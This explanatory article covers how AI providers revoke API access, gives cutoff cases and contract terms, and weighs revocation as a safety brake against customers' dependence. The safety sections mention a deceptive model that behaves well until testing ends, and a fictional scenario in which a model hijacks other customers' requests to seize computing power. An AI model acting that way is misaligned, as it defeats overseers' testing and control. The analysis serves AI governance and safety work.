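# Revocation of API access by AI model providers and what the cases show

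## How access to a hosted model is cut off

Most people and companies that use a leading AI model never hold a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to a hosted model, which runs on computers controlled by its developer or a cloud partner. The provider is the company that develops the model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI for the GPT models or Anthropic for Claude. Individuals mostly use a chat app. Businesses more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its answers. An integrator is a company that builds a provider's model into a product, such as a code editor or a help desk, for its own users.

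Every request to a hosted model goes to machines the provider controls, so the provider can refuse any request. Revocation means withdrawing access that a user or customer already had. The provider can do this with very little work by changing a record on its own side, which makes the next request fail. It doesn't need to touch the customer's computers.

### The path of a request

Suppose a company sells a program that summarises legal contracts. When a user asks for a summary, the program sends the model provider a request containing the contract, some instructions, the name of a model and an API key, a long secret string that identifies the company's account. The provider's servers run several checks before the model processes the contract, and may run them in a different order from the one given here.

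The provider first checks the API key. If the check fails, the program receives a short error message with the code 401. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a 401 can mean that the key is malformed, revoked or expired. OpenAI's *Error codes* lists more causes, including a typing mistake, a deactivated key and an organisation that no longer exists. An engineer who sees a 401 therefore cannot tell from the code alone whether the provider has cut off the company's access or a colleague has pasted the key incorrectly.

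A valid key works only if its account has the right permissions and funds. Anthropic's servers return a 403 error when the key lacks permission for what the program requested, and a 402 when there is a billing problem. OpenAI's servers return a 429 when prepaid credit runs out.

OpenAI also restricts access by location. It answers requests from unsupported countries with a 403 error and runs a similar check earlier, when someone signs up or creates a key, according to its *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*. The check uses the network address of the machine that makes the call, which may be far from the person using the model. Routing calls through a cloud gateway does not reliably hide their origin, according to a *FAQ* on OpenAI's developer forum. The check can also confuse honest customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*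 describes a developer who got a warning email in 2024 about traffic from unsupported countries but could not find out which of several project keys was responsible. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support staff pointed to China or Hong Kong. The source was apparently an app on Cloudflare's network that accounted for about 5 percent of the traffic.

The server checks the model name last. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the server returns a 404 error, even though the key still works and the account is in good standing. This happened to every customer of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the reply his test script received about a minute after the same request had succeeded: "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8."

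What happens next depends on the integrator's code. Anthropic's software library automatically retries after temporary failures, such as dropped connections, rate limits and server errors. By default it retries twice, with growing pauses. Claude Code, the company's own coding tool, retries up to ten times before it shows the user an error, according to its documentation. Retrying does not help with a revoked key or a missing model, because neither is a temporary failure. Anthropic also advises developers to have their programs react to an error's type and not to the wording of its message. A program that follows this sensible advice registers only "not found". Unless the programmer has planned for the case, the suggestion to use Opus 4.8 goes unnoticed until someone reads the logs, perhaps hours later. The user may see an error box, an endless spinner, or nothing unusual because the program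 has switched models.

Many companies use a provider's model only through a cloud channel, meaning another company's cloud, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for this, more parties can refuse a request. The customer's own administrators can set a policy that denies every model except those on a list, as the AWS Security Blog explains, and Anthropic's models also require a first-use form. AWS can suspend the customer. The model's seller also has a say, because AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* states that anyone who uses an outside model on Bedrock agrees to the seller's terms too. An older version of Anthropic's Bedrock terms also required customers to comply with AWS's policies. A Bedrock customer must therefore follow both companies' rules, but it also has a second set of credentials, so losing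 its account at Anthropic need not, on its own, stop its requests through AWS.

### Four scopes

The narrowest revocation covers a single account. The provider disables one login or organisation together with its keys, but the person behind it may try to open another. A revocation can also cover a customer, such as a company, across all its accounts. Deleting a key is not enough for this, because a company may have several accounts, staff with personal subscriptions, and access through a cloud platform.

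A broader cutoff refuses everyone in a country, or every company with certain owners, wherever that company operates. A server can estimate a customer's country from a network address, but it cannot tell who owns the company, so enforcing an ownership rule depends on paperwork and questions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and what they use the service for.

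The widest scope is a whole model, which the provider withdraws from everyone. Technically, this may be the easiest of the four to carry out on the provider's own servers, because the provider only has to remove the model's name from a list and doesn't have to identify anyone, as it would to cut off one determined user.

### Measures short of revocation

A provider can also restrict a customer without revoking access, most commonly through a rate limit, which caps how many requests, or how much text, the customer may send in a given time. Most rate limits exist to share out capacity and don't imply wrongdoing. OpenAI also assigns each organisation a monthly usage limit, separate from any budget the customer sets for itself, and a customer that reaches it must ask OpenAI for a higher one. When a customer's traffic jumps suddenly, OpenAI's servers can return a "Slow Down" error, and the customer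 is then supposed to return to its earlier rate for at least fifteen minutes. If a provider sets a limit low enough, the effect is close to revocation. In June 2025 the coding tool Windsurf lost nearly all of its direct capacity for Claude models, which was little different in practice from a cutoff.

Providers can also remove features while leaving the model available. OpenAI's *Service Terms* allow it to remove a GPT, a user-built custom version of ChatGPT, at any time, for any reason and without notice. Some features disappear in ordinary upgrades. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, does not support forced tool use, a setting that makes the model call an outside program, and requests that include it fail with a 400 error. Software that relies on the setting breaks, even though the provider is not punishing the customer.

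Withholding future models affects a customer more slowly. The provider keeps serving the models the customer already uses but does not offer it new ones. Nothing stops working immediately, but the customer's disadvantage grows as competitors move to better models.

Finally, a provider or an integrator can reroute requests to a fallback model when the first choice is unavailable. The Fable 5 error message named a fallback, but Anthropic's server did not pass Willison's request on to it, so the customer had to change the model name. Automatic rerouting would have kept more software running, but some customers would have received a different model's answers without noticing.

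### What revocation cannot reach

All of these measures block future requests but leave the customer with the answers the model has already delivered. Both OpenAI and Anthropic assign ownership of those answers to the customer. After a contract ends, OpenAI deletes the customer's content from its own systems, normally within thirty days, but this does not remove the copies on the customer's computers. This matters most for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, because a user who has collected enough answers before the cutoff can continue training without the account.

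Many models now work as agents that send emails, change files and run programs, and closing an account does not undo these actions. Code that a model wrote can also keep running after access to the model ends. Revocation does not work on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download and run. The developer can stop distributing such a model but cannot withdraw the copies people already have.

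### What the contracts allow

Contracts distinguish suspension, which stops access while the agreement continues, from termination, which ends the agreement. Suspension is the faster of the two.

OpenAI's current agreement with business customers took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary from a service that archives companies' terms, gives three grounds for suspension: a legal requirement, a violation of the agreement or of OpenAI's policies, and the need to prevent harm. The Services Agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 had the same first two, with the third worded as preventing or ending a "Security Emergency". Anthropic's list is longer. Its terms, which carry the date 17 June 2025 according to ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right*, allow suspension for

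- a risk to the service or an attack on it
- a violation by the customer or by any of the customer's users, which includes breaking the ban on building competing products
- a legal prohibition, or a material increase in the cost of serving the customer
- a decision by one of Anthropic's own vendors to cut Anthropic off.

Because of the words "any User", a single user can give grounds for suspending the whole product of an integrator with a million users. OpenAI's 2025 text had a milder first step, in which OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend the offending user and act itself if the customer did not.

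The two companies differ more sharply on termination. Anthropic may end the contract without giving a reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to serve the customer. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI could terminate only if the customer failed to cure a material breach within 30 days, became insolvent or went out of business. However, its contracts ran for fixed terms, and it could decline to renew them.

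On paper, AWS gives Bedrock customers a chance to respond before it suspends their access. Under a 2024 copy of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may ask a customer about its use after an automated system flags a possible violation, and may suspend access if the customer is unwilling or unable to comply with the rules. AWS must give notice when it discontinues a service altogether, but its Customer Agreement makes exceptions for emergencies, risks of harm to AWS or its services, intellectual property claims and compliance with law. In those cases, AWS still promises as much notice as is "reasonably practicable".

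None of the three promises a fixed period of warning before an urgent cutoff. In its 2025 text, OpenAI committed to reasonable efforts to notify the customer first, but could skip this where necessary. Anthropic commits to reasonable efforts to give written notice, but not necessarily before the suspension. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* were somewhat more generous. They allowed suspension for breaking a policy only if the breach was "repeated or material", and OpenAI undertook to try to give the customer a chance to fix the problem first. They also let OpenAI act on any credible risk of harm or liability, so their replacement was not less generous in every respect.

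Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's contract includes an appeal procedure for customers that think they were suspended by mistake. Both companies promise to work towards restoring access once the customer has fixed the problem that led to the suspension, but this does little for a customer that denies there was a problem. That customer must try to settle the dispute informally, for 45 days with Anthropic or 60 with OpenAI, and then go to binding arbitration. Anthropic's terms also allow a request to a court for an injunction. The suspension stays in force in the meantime. PulseAugur's *OpenAI suspends user accounts by mistake* reproduces a post in which OpenAI admitted that it had wrongly suspended some accounts and was restoring them.

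When access ends, the provider mostly keeps the customer's money. OpenAI's fees are non-refundable unless the law or the contract provides otherwise. Under the 2025 text, any unpaid part of a minimum commitment fell due immediately on termination, unless the customer had ended the contract for cause. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* also allow the company to suspend or terminate a prepaid balance. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. For other claims, it caps liability at twelve months' fees and excludes the cost of buying a substitute, which is probably the first bill an integrator would have to pay after losing access.

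These are the default terms, and a buyer with enough bargaining power can get better ones. In its terms for US government customers, which the General Services Administration approved in April 2026, OpenAI gave up the right to suspend a customer solely for violating the agreement. A suspension may last only as long as reasonably necessary, OpenAI must keep meeting its obligations during a dispute, and the customer gets a proportionate refund if OpenAI discontinues a service it has paid for.

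### The main cases

The Decoder covered the 2024 cases in the table, and a developers' web page, *Anthropic ToS Changes 2025*, lists the two from 2025.

| Date | Who cut off whom | Scope | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI and Microsoft: five state-linked hacking groups | Account | Malicious cyber activity |
| May 2024 | OpenAI: operators of covert propaganda campaigns | Account | Influence operations |
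| 9 July 2024 | OpenAI: API users in unsupported countries | Territory | Location outside the supported list |
| June 2025 | Anthropic: Windsurf | Customer | Limited computing capacity |
| August 2025 | Anthropic: OpenAI | Customer | Breach of the terms on competing use |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic: all users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Whole model | US export control directive citing national security |

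## The view that revocable access is a safety control

A provider that can refuse any request can also stop serving a model that turns out to be dangerous. Some AI safety researchers see this as a strong reason to host powerful models instead of publishing them. Toby Shevlane set out the idea in *Structured access* (2022). The developer keeps the model and lets people use it only through "controlled, arm's length interactions", such as API calls. It has to limit what users can do with the model and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. If a capability later proves harmful, the developer can withdraw it, but it cannot take back information it has already shared.

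Shevlane was mainly concerned with how to release a model. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers what a company should do when a model it has already released becomes a threat. It starts from the expectation that testing before release will miss some dangers, because the tests are immature and nobody can test every use. Some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other software or is attacked by someone determined, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

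A model can become more dangerous after release without any retraining. In one hypothetical scenario, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour, which makes it practical to run the model as an agent. Journalists later discover that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country. Testing the model alone would probably not have revealed this danger, which came from the looser rate limit and from software that users built around the model.

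### The "Deployment Corrections" framework

O'Brien and colleagues use "deployment correction" to mean any restriction a developer places on a model already in use. They describe five kinds, which a developer can combine.

| What the developer restricts | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups, or serve only an approved list |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications |
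| Capabilities and features | Filter dangerous outputs, stop customers from training the model further, limit how far it can act on its own |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, block web browsing and other tools |
| The whole model | Withdraw it from the market, cut power to the machines that host it, destroy it |

The approved list is useful because it lets a company withdraw a model from nearly everyone while emergency services or energy companies keep using it.

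The response process has four stages, adapted from cybersecurity, and much of the work comes before any incident. During *preparation*, the company writes down the threats it fears and the evidence that would trigger a response, such as proof that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. In that case, staff would hold an emergency meeting and restrict the model to safety-critical customers, while everyone else went back to the previous generation. The plan also has to name the people who can give the order. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. The company should also agree with customers on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and its contracts should allow it to impose the restrictions.

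*Monitoring* combines repeated tests of the released model, automated scanning of prompts and answers, and reports from users, outside researchers and the press. Staff sort the alerts into real incidents, harmless activity they already know about, and false alarms. A real incident leads to *execution*, in which the company alerts the government and any other developers whose models may have the same fault, judges how severe the incident is, and contains the harm. Containment may only require disabling one account. Repairing the cause can take much longer, because it may require changing the model and checking that the change has not broken something else. Safety-critical customers move to their fallbacks in the meantime.

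In the last stage, *recovery*, the company tests the repaired model, ideally with outsiders, before it restores service. It tells customers what happened, considers refunds, and works out why its earlier checks failed. If it can't find a reliable repair, it should keep the model offline.

In one scenario, the whole process takes a single night. A user asks one copy of a model to develop a universal antiviral drug, and the copy hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power. As a result, between one and two in the morning, about 15 percent of the model's answers have nothing to do with the prompts. Customers mark so many answers as unsatisfactory that an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows the written plan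 and shuts the model down completely. The team learns only afterwards that the model was responsible.

In this fictional scenario, the team stopped the harm by fully withdrawing access while it was still wrong about the cause. This is probably the best feature of a full withdrawal, because filtering outputs or retraining the model would have required a correct diagnosis first.

### Four conditions

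For a cutoff to protect people, the provider must notice the danger, decide to act, and be able to cut off access, and the cutoff must then hold.

Hosting most obviously helps a provider notice problems, because prompts and answers pass through its machines. O'Brien and colleagues still expect difficulties. Staff may have too much data to review, or may start ignoring alarms after too many false ones. A patient attacker can space out suspicious requests so that nobody connects them, and slow social harms may never look like incidents. One proposal, *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), would have developers write a formal safety argument before release, treat any event that weakens a claim in it as an incident, and report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would learn of problems before they caused damage, but only of those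 the developer had discovered.

A company can more easily defend its decision to act if it has fixed its threshold in advance. Some harms develop too quickly for a company to hold a meeting first, and for those O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers. Company policies can be much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faulted one company's policy for promising removal from the market as a last resort without saying precisely what would trigger it. This leaves whoever is in charge at the time to set the threshold, when customers' dependence on the model may weigh heavily against acting.

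A company that hosts its own model can easily cut off access. This becomes harder when a partner also holds a copy of the weights, which is why O'Brien and colleagues want contracts that require partners to cut off access when the developer orders it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing models while they run, across monitoring, verification and enforcement. Major providers already had the technology for fifteen of them in commercial use. But the ratings assumed that a cooperative company was running the model and that its users had low to medium capability. Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

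Whether a cutoff works depends a good deal on the kind of danger. If a particular model is misbehaving, as in the antiviral scenario, shutting down every copy ends the problem unless a copy has escaped or someone has stolen the weights. If the danger is a capability, such as skill at finding software flaws, a user can get around the cutoff by switching to another account, route or good enough model. This is called displacement, and it is the hardest part of the argument to defend.

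### The comparison with open-weight models

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a broad expert review, noted that nobody can ensure all those copies receive safety updates either. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, so it is less likely to notice a danger.

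Organisations that support open release accept that it cannot be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written on behalf of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which has itself released open models. It calls open release one-directional, because a company can publish a closed model later but can never close a published one. Access to a closed model can be restored after it is withdrawn. The US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 less than three weeks after the June 2026 cutoff (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

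When OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* acknowledged that attackers could retrain them for harm and that the company would have no way to add protections or "to revoke access". OpenAI therefore tested before release what attackers might do later, by retraining the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. Even then, the model stayed below the capability level that OpenAI classes as high.

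The protections built into a model are cheap to remove once people have the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 in computing costs. It also cites a team that stripped the protections from a closed model through the provider's retraining service. Hosting did not prevent that attack, but a provider that discovers such an attack can switch off the service or the account.

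Tse and colleagues therefore want stricter capability limits for open models before release, and they accept more risk in hosted models because controlled access reduces some of it. This is reasonable but risky. A company that counts on being able to withdraw a model may release something it would otherwise have held back, and if the cutoff then fails, the public is exposed to the extra risk without the protection that was meant to offset it. O'Brien and colleagues similarly worried that competition would lead companies to play down risks before release and rely too heavily on corrections afterwards.

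Other proposals would make revocability part of regulation. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that a high-risk AI system should need an operating certificate, which an authority could suspend after an incident or if the system changed beyond its approved scope. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, in which developers could share a capable model more openly as they showed it was safe.

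The best-known current defender is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. In the text on Anthropic's website, he objected to more capable open models on the grounds that developers can barely guard or monitor them and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He was responding to critics who accused Anthropic of shielding its closed-model business from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The suspicion is natural because Anthropic sells hosted access, but OpenAI also said in its own model card that released weights cannot be recalled, and it later signed the industry letter in favour of open weights that had set off the dispute.

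The 235 companies that signed the letter offer a better reply than the charge of self-interest. In a passage quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development*, they argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because such models can be breached, be misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Open weights let outside researchers inspect a model, and let defenders run it on their own machines without depending on one supplier. These are real advantages, and they directly affect whether anyone notices a danger, but no one can recall a model once its weights are published.

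### What a leaky cutoff still buys

Defenders of revocable access mostly concede the objection that determined people will get round a cutoff. They answer that a cutoff can still be worth having if it delays misuse or makes it more expensive, and that it should be only one of several barriers. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) presents deployment corrections in this way, as a backstop for risks that testing before release has missed.

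The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* against restricting dangerous capabilities indefinitely, but her reasoning supports delaying access to them. The first model with a given ability may need a world-class computing cluster, though often a similar one can run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A permanent ban would have to cover more and more people and would become less effective. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the related point that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because everyone building them needed enriched uranium.

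Toner still values a short delay. She calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For example, power grid operators could improve their security, and governments could tighten the screening of DNA orders or stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had earlier urged the same kind of preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arguing that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Toner does not extend her argument to models that escape human control, because she is much less confident that society could adapt to them in time.

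The value of delaying access to an AI model depends on who is delayed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives each group a rate, λ, at which its members find an adequate substitute for a restricted model. The chance that a member still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λt). The baseline rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 a year, which leaves 62 percent of them without a substitute after six months and 39 percent after a year. For people who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, the rate may be close to zero, in which case a restriction would keep nearly all of them out. Commey assumed these rates and used them to compare ways of releasing AI models. The same arithmetic should also apply to withdrawing access, as long as users have not already saved what they need.

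In Commey's model, a restriction also gives attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey sets the substitution rate for ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, at only 0.70, because they have less money and fewer illicit routes to access. At that rate, half of them would still lack a substitute after a year. The restriction may still do more good than harm overall by keeping casual misusers out.

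This favours the approved list over withdrawing a model from everyone for long. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example of selective access. According to The Next Web, it gives vetted organisations early use of the company's cyber models to find and fix security flaws, without giving them the weights. In Commey's model, such a head start is useful only if the defenders finish deploying their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public.

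Cutting off access may not give defenders much time. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The gap was shrinking, and for some abilities it had almost disappeared. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that on one test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, OpenAI's open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the leading American models. A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders have a patch ready to install, but it would do little for a water utility that needs two years to replace its control systems.

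## The view that dependence will keep the brake from being used

The emergency brake is a revocation that quickly stops a dangerous model for all or most users. Sceptics accept that a provider can stop serving a model within minutes, but they doubt that it would do so once hospitals, banks and software companies had built their work around that model. They expect the brake to become harder to use as more people come to rely on the model.

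David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

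Collingridge used "control cost" to mean the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. This cost rises as people and organisations come to rely on a technology, which also gives them a reason to defend it. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone. People therefore know when a restriction would hurt them, but often don't know when it would protect them.

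O'Brien and colleagues, who want providers to be able to withdraw models, saw the same problem in hosted AI. They expected dependence to worsen as models gained users and moved into more sensitive work, and they thought customers, shareholders and possibly regulators would then press companies not to restrict the models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, but little software depended on either by then. The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the US government ordered, is a weak counterexample for the same reason. Blockchain Commons, which advocates computing that users control themselves, said the immediate disruption was minor because the models were only days old and Anthropic's other models kept running.

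### Dependence that nobody chose

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how heavy dependence on AI could arise without anyone deciding on it. Companies that hand more decisions to AI gain an advantage over those that keep close human supervision, and many small changes add up as each person follows local incentives. The paper's subject is much broader than API access. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and judgement. But the same mechanism also applies to dependence on a single supplier.

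Suppose three teams at an insurer start using the same hosted model, one to summarise claims, one to draft letters and one to flag possible fraud. Each manager could justify the choice and reverse it within a week. Two years later the fraud system reads the summaries, the letters quote the fraud scores, and the help desk software the insurer bought from an integrator turns out to run on the same model. The insurer now has deep integration, meaning it uses the model in so many connected tasks that replacing it would take months. Its board never discussed whether one supplier should be able to stop the insurer's work.

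The old way of working may also disappear. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon take over. If the insurer has stopped training claims handlers, it has lost the staff who might have replaced the model.

Technical details make it harder to leave a provider. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, explains that an application may rely on features only one provider offers, so moving can require new tests, rebuilt workflows and retrained staff. Providers also bundle models with analytics and developer tools that become part of a customer's operations. A company that dislikes an update to an ordinary software library can usually keep running the old version, but *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source applications change models, notes that customers of a hosted model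 cannot. Only customers who need a model continually are exposed to a later cutoff. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an effort to build a fully open search agent, distinguishes this need from using an outside model once, for instance to create a dataset.

Providers have commercial reasons to encourage this dependence. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) describes alliances of cloud companies and model developers that compete mainly to embed their products in business operations, and less on the technical quality of their models.

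*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That matters for the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but a business such as the insurer would remain dependent on a hosted model even if the model never improved again.

### When a cutoff is worth its cost

The sceptics claim that dependence makes a cutoff harder to justify, and that a provider would hold back even from a justified one. These claims are easy to confuse, and a simple calculation helps to separate them.

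Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm the model would do if nobody intervened, *s* the share of that harm a cutoff would prevent, and *C* the cost of the cutoff to customers. If the provider leaves the model running, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If it cuts the model off, the expected harm falls to *p* × (1 − *s*) × *H*, but customers bear the cost *C* whether or not the danger was real. Cutting off is therefore justified when

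*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *s* × *H* gives the threshold that *p* has to exceed, *C* / (*s* × *H*).

The numbers in these examples are invented. Suppose the harm would be $100 billion and a cutoff would prevent half of it. If few customers depend on the model and a cutoff would cost them $0.1 billion, the chance of danger must exceed 0.2 percent to justify it. If many depend on the model and the cost is $10 billion, the threshold is 20 percent. The same evidence of the same danger, putting its chance at 5 percent, would easily justify a cutoff in the first case but fall well short in the second.

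This is the best version of the dependence argument because it doesn't require anyone to be greedy or careless. A conscientious provider that counted every customer's losses would also wait for stronger evidence. Those losses may include deaths, since O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries a shutdown could itself kill people.

In the formula, the provider decides only once. In practice, the provider can often wait and learn more, which is sensible if the harm develops slowly but very dangerous if it develops within hours.

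Dependence may also distort the estimate of *p*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that political pressure leads people to resolve scientific uncertainty in favour of catching more fish. The staff who judge whether an AI model is dangerous could face similar pressure from colleagues who know what would be lost in a shutdown. Dependence would then lower the estimate as well as raise the threshold it has to pass.

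### Whether integration raises the threshold

The example favours the sceptics because it kept the harm fixed while the cost of a cutoff grew a hundredfold. A model that runs payments, writes production code and controls equipment can do more damage than one that answers questions in a chat window. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) expect economic and strategic pressure to move AI into higher-stakes work with wider permissions. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could acquire, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong, even an ordinary malfunction.

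The threshold therefore rises only if *C* grows faster than *s* × *H*. If both grow tenfold, it stays where it was.

| Invented case | Harm (*H*) | Share prevented (*s*) | Cost (*C*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little dependence | $100 billion | 0.5 | $0.1 billion | 0.2% |
| Deep integration, same harm | $100 billion | 0.5 | $10 billion | 20% |
| Deep integration, ten times the harm | $1,000 billion | 0.5 | $10 billion | 2% |
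| Ten times the harm, less of it preventable | $1,000 billion | 0.1 | $10 billion | 10% |

The last row allows that integration may make a cutoff less effective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If other systems and people have already acted on a model's outputs, switching off the model may leave the wider process running.

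Which row is most accurate probably depends on the kind of danger. If the model itself malfunctions or pursues the wrong goals, the harm grows with the number of systems it can reach, and the disruption from a cutoff grows for much the same reason, so the threshold may barely move. If a few people misuse the model, for example to design a pathogen, the harm they could do hardly depends on how many insurers use the same model for claims, but the disruption from withdrawing it from everyone does. Such people may also find another model, which lowers *s*. The dependence argument is therefore strongest against withdrawing a whole model to stop misuse, and weaker when the model itself is the problem.

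*C* could also grow faster than the number of customers. One company that loses access to its model can hire contractors or switch to a rival provider. If thousands lose access at once, the contractors will be busy and the rival may not have enough computing capacity. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be for a deeply integrated model, so the formula cannot show whether deep integration raises the threshold.

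### The provider's own costs

The *C* in the formula is society's cost, which consists mainly of customers' losses. A provider deciding in its own interest would instead count refunds, damage to its reputation and customers lost to rivals. It would count the prevented harm only to the extent that the harm would have hurt the provider through lawsuits or lost trust.

Suppose again that a cutoff would prevent half of a $100 billion harm and cost customers $1 billion. Society's threshold for a cutoff is then a 2 percent chance of danger. Now suppose the provider would bear only $1 billion of the $50 billion in preventable harm, and that a cutoff would cost it $0.3 billion in business. The provider's threshold is 30 percent. If the chance of danger is between 2 and 30 percent, the cutoff would be good for society and bad for the company.

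Part of this gap comes from customers who move to competitors. The provider loses their revenue but the competitors gain it, so society mainly loses what the customers spend on switching. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a cautious company would lose business this way while a less cautious one kept selling. They also feared that open models would soon gain the capability that had prompted the withdrawal, so withdrawing access would bring little lasting safety.

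A provider might also cut off dependent customers too readily. Anthropic's standard terms exclude liability for losses from a suspension, so it wouldn't bear most of its customers' losses. Deep integration may also reduce the business it loses at first, because customers that need months to replace a model can't leave in a week. To infer reluctance from dependence, the sceptics therefore have to show that customers' losses would harm the provider through departures, lawsuits or political pressure.

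Political pressure may be the most likely of these. The forum post *Can't we just unplug it?* compares a widely used AI system to a bank that is too big to fail. Everyone who benefits from the system has some reason to resist its removal, and the post's author asks who the "we" in the title would be. The author expected people's attachment to AI companions to matter perhaps as much as economic dependence. A reader replied that shutting AI systems down could become unthinkable even if everyone agreed there was a 1 percent chance they would be used to cause human extinction. With a harm that large, the formula would favour a cutoff almost regardless of the losses it caused. The reader was predicting that people would refuse a cutoff even when it was justified. A threshold can't show whether they would, because that depends on who gives the order and how they behave under pressure.

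O'Brien and colleagues suggest ways to bring the provider's interest closer to society's. AI companies could pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, so that a company forced to withdraw a model would recover part of the cost. Governments could penalise companies that fail to withdraw a dangerous model. Contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime could make an exception for emergencies, so that the provider would not feel pressed to restore a dangerous model early.

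### Making the brake cheaper to use

Defenders of revocation have a good reply to the cost argument, which is that *C* depends partly on preparation. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not consider his dilemma insurmountable. He recommended keeping several technical options available, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover and correct quickly. For a company that buys AI, this would mean keeping a second model ready and testing it in advance.

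A provider can also limit access to an approved list instead of withdrawing the model from everyone. Suppose this lowered the cost from $10 billion to $1 billion, while the share of a $100 billion harm prevented fell only from 0.5 to 0.4. The chance of danger needed to justify acting would drop from 20 percent to 2.5 percent. At a 5 percent chance, the partial measure would be worthwhile, while full withdrawal would cost more than it saved in expectation.

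The history of American coal power gives this reply some support. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that pollution from coal plants caused 23,600 deaths in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after the government had tightened controls. The country reduced the harm from a technology it still depended on. But, as the sceptics would expect, it also kept the plants running while their pollution killed thousands of people a year.

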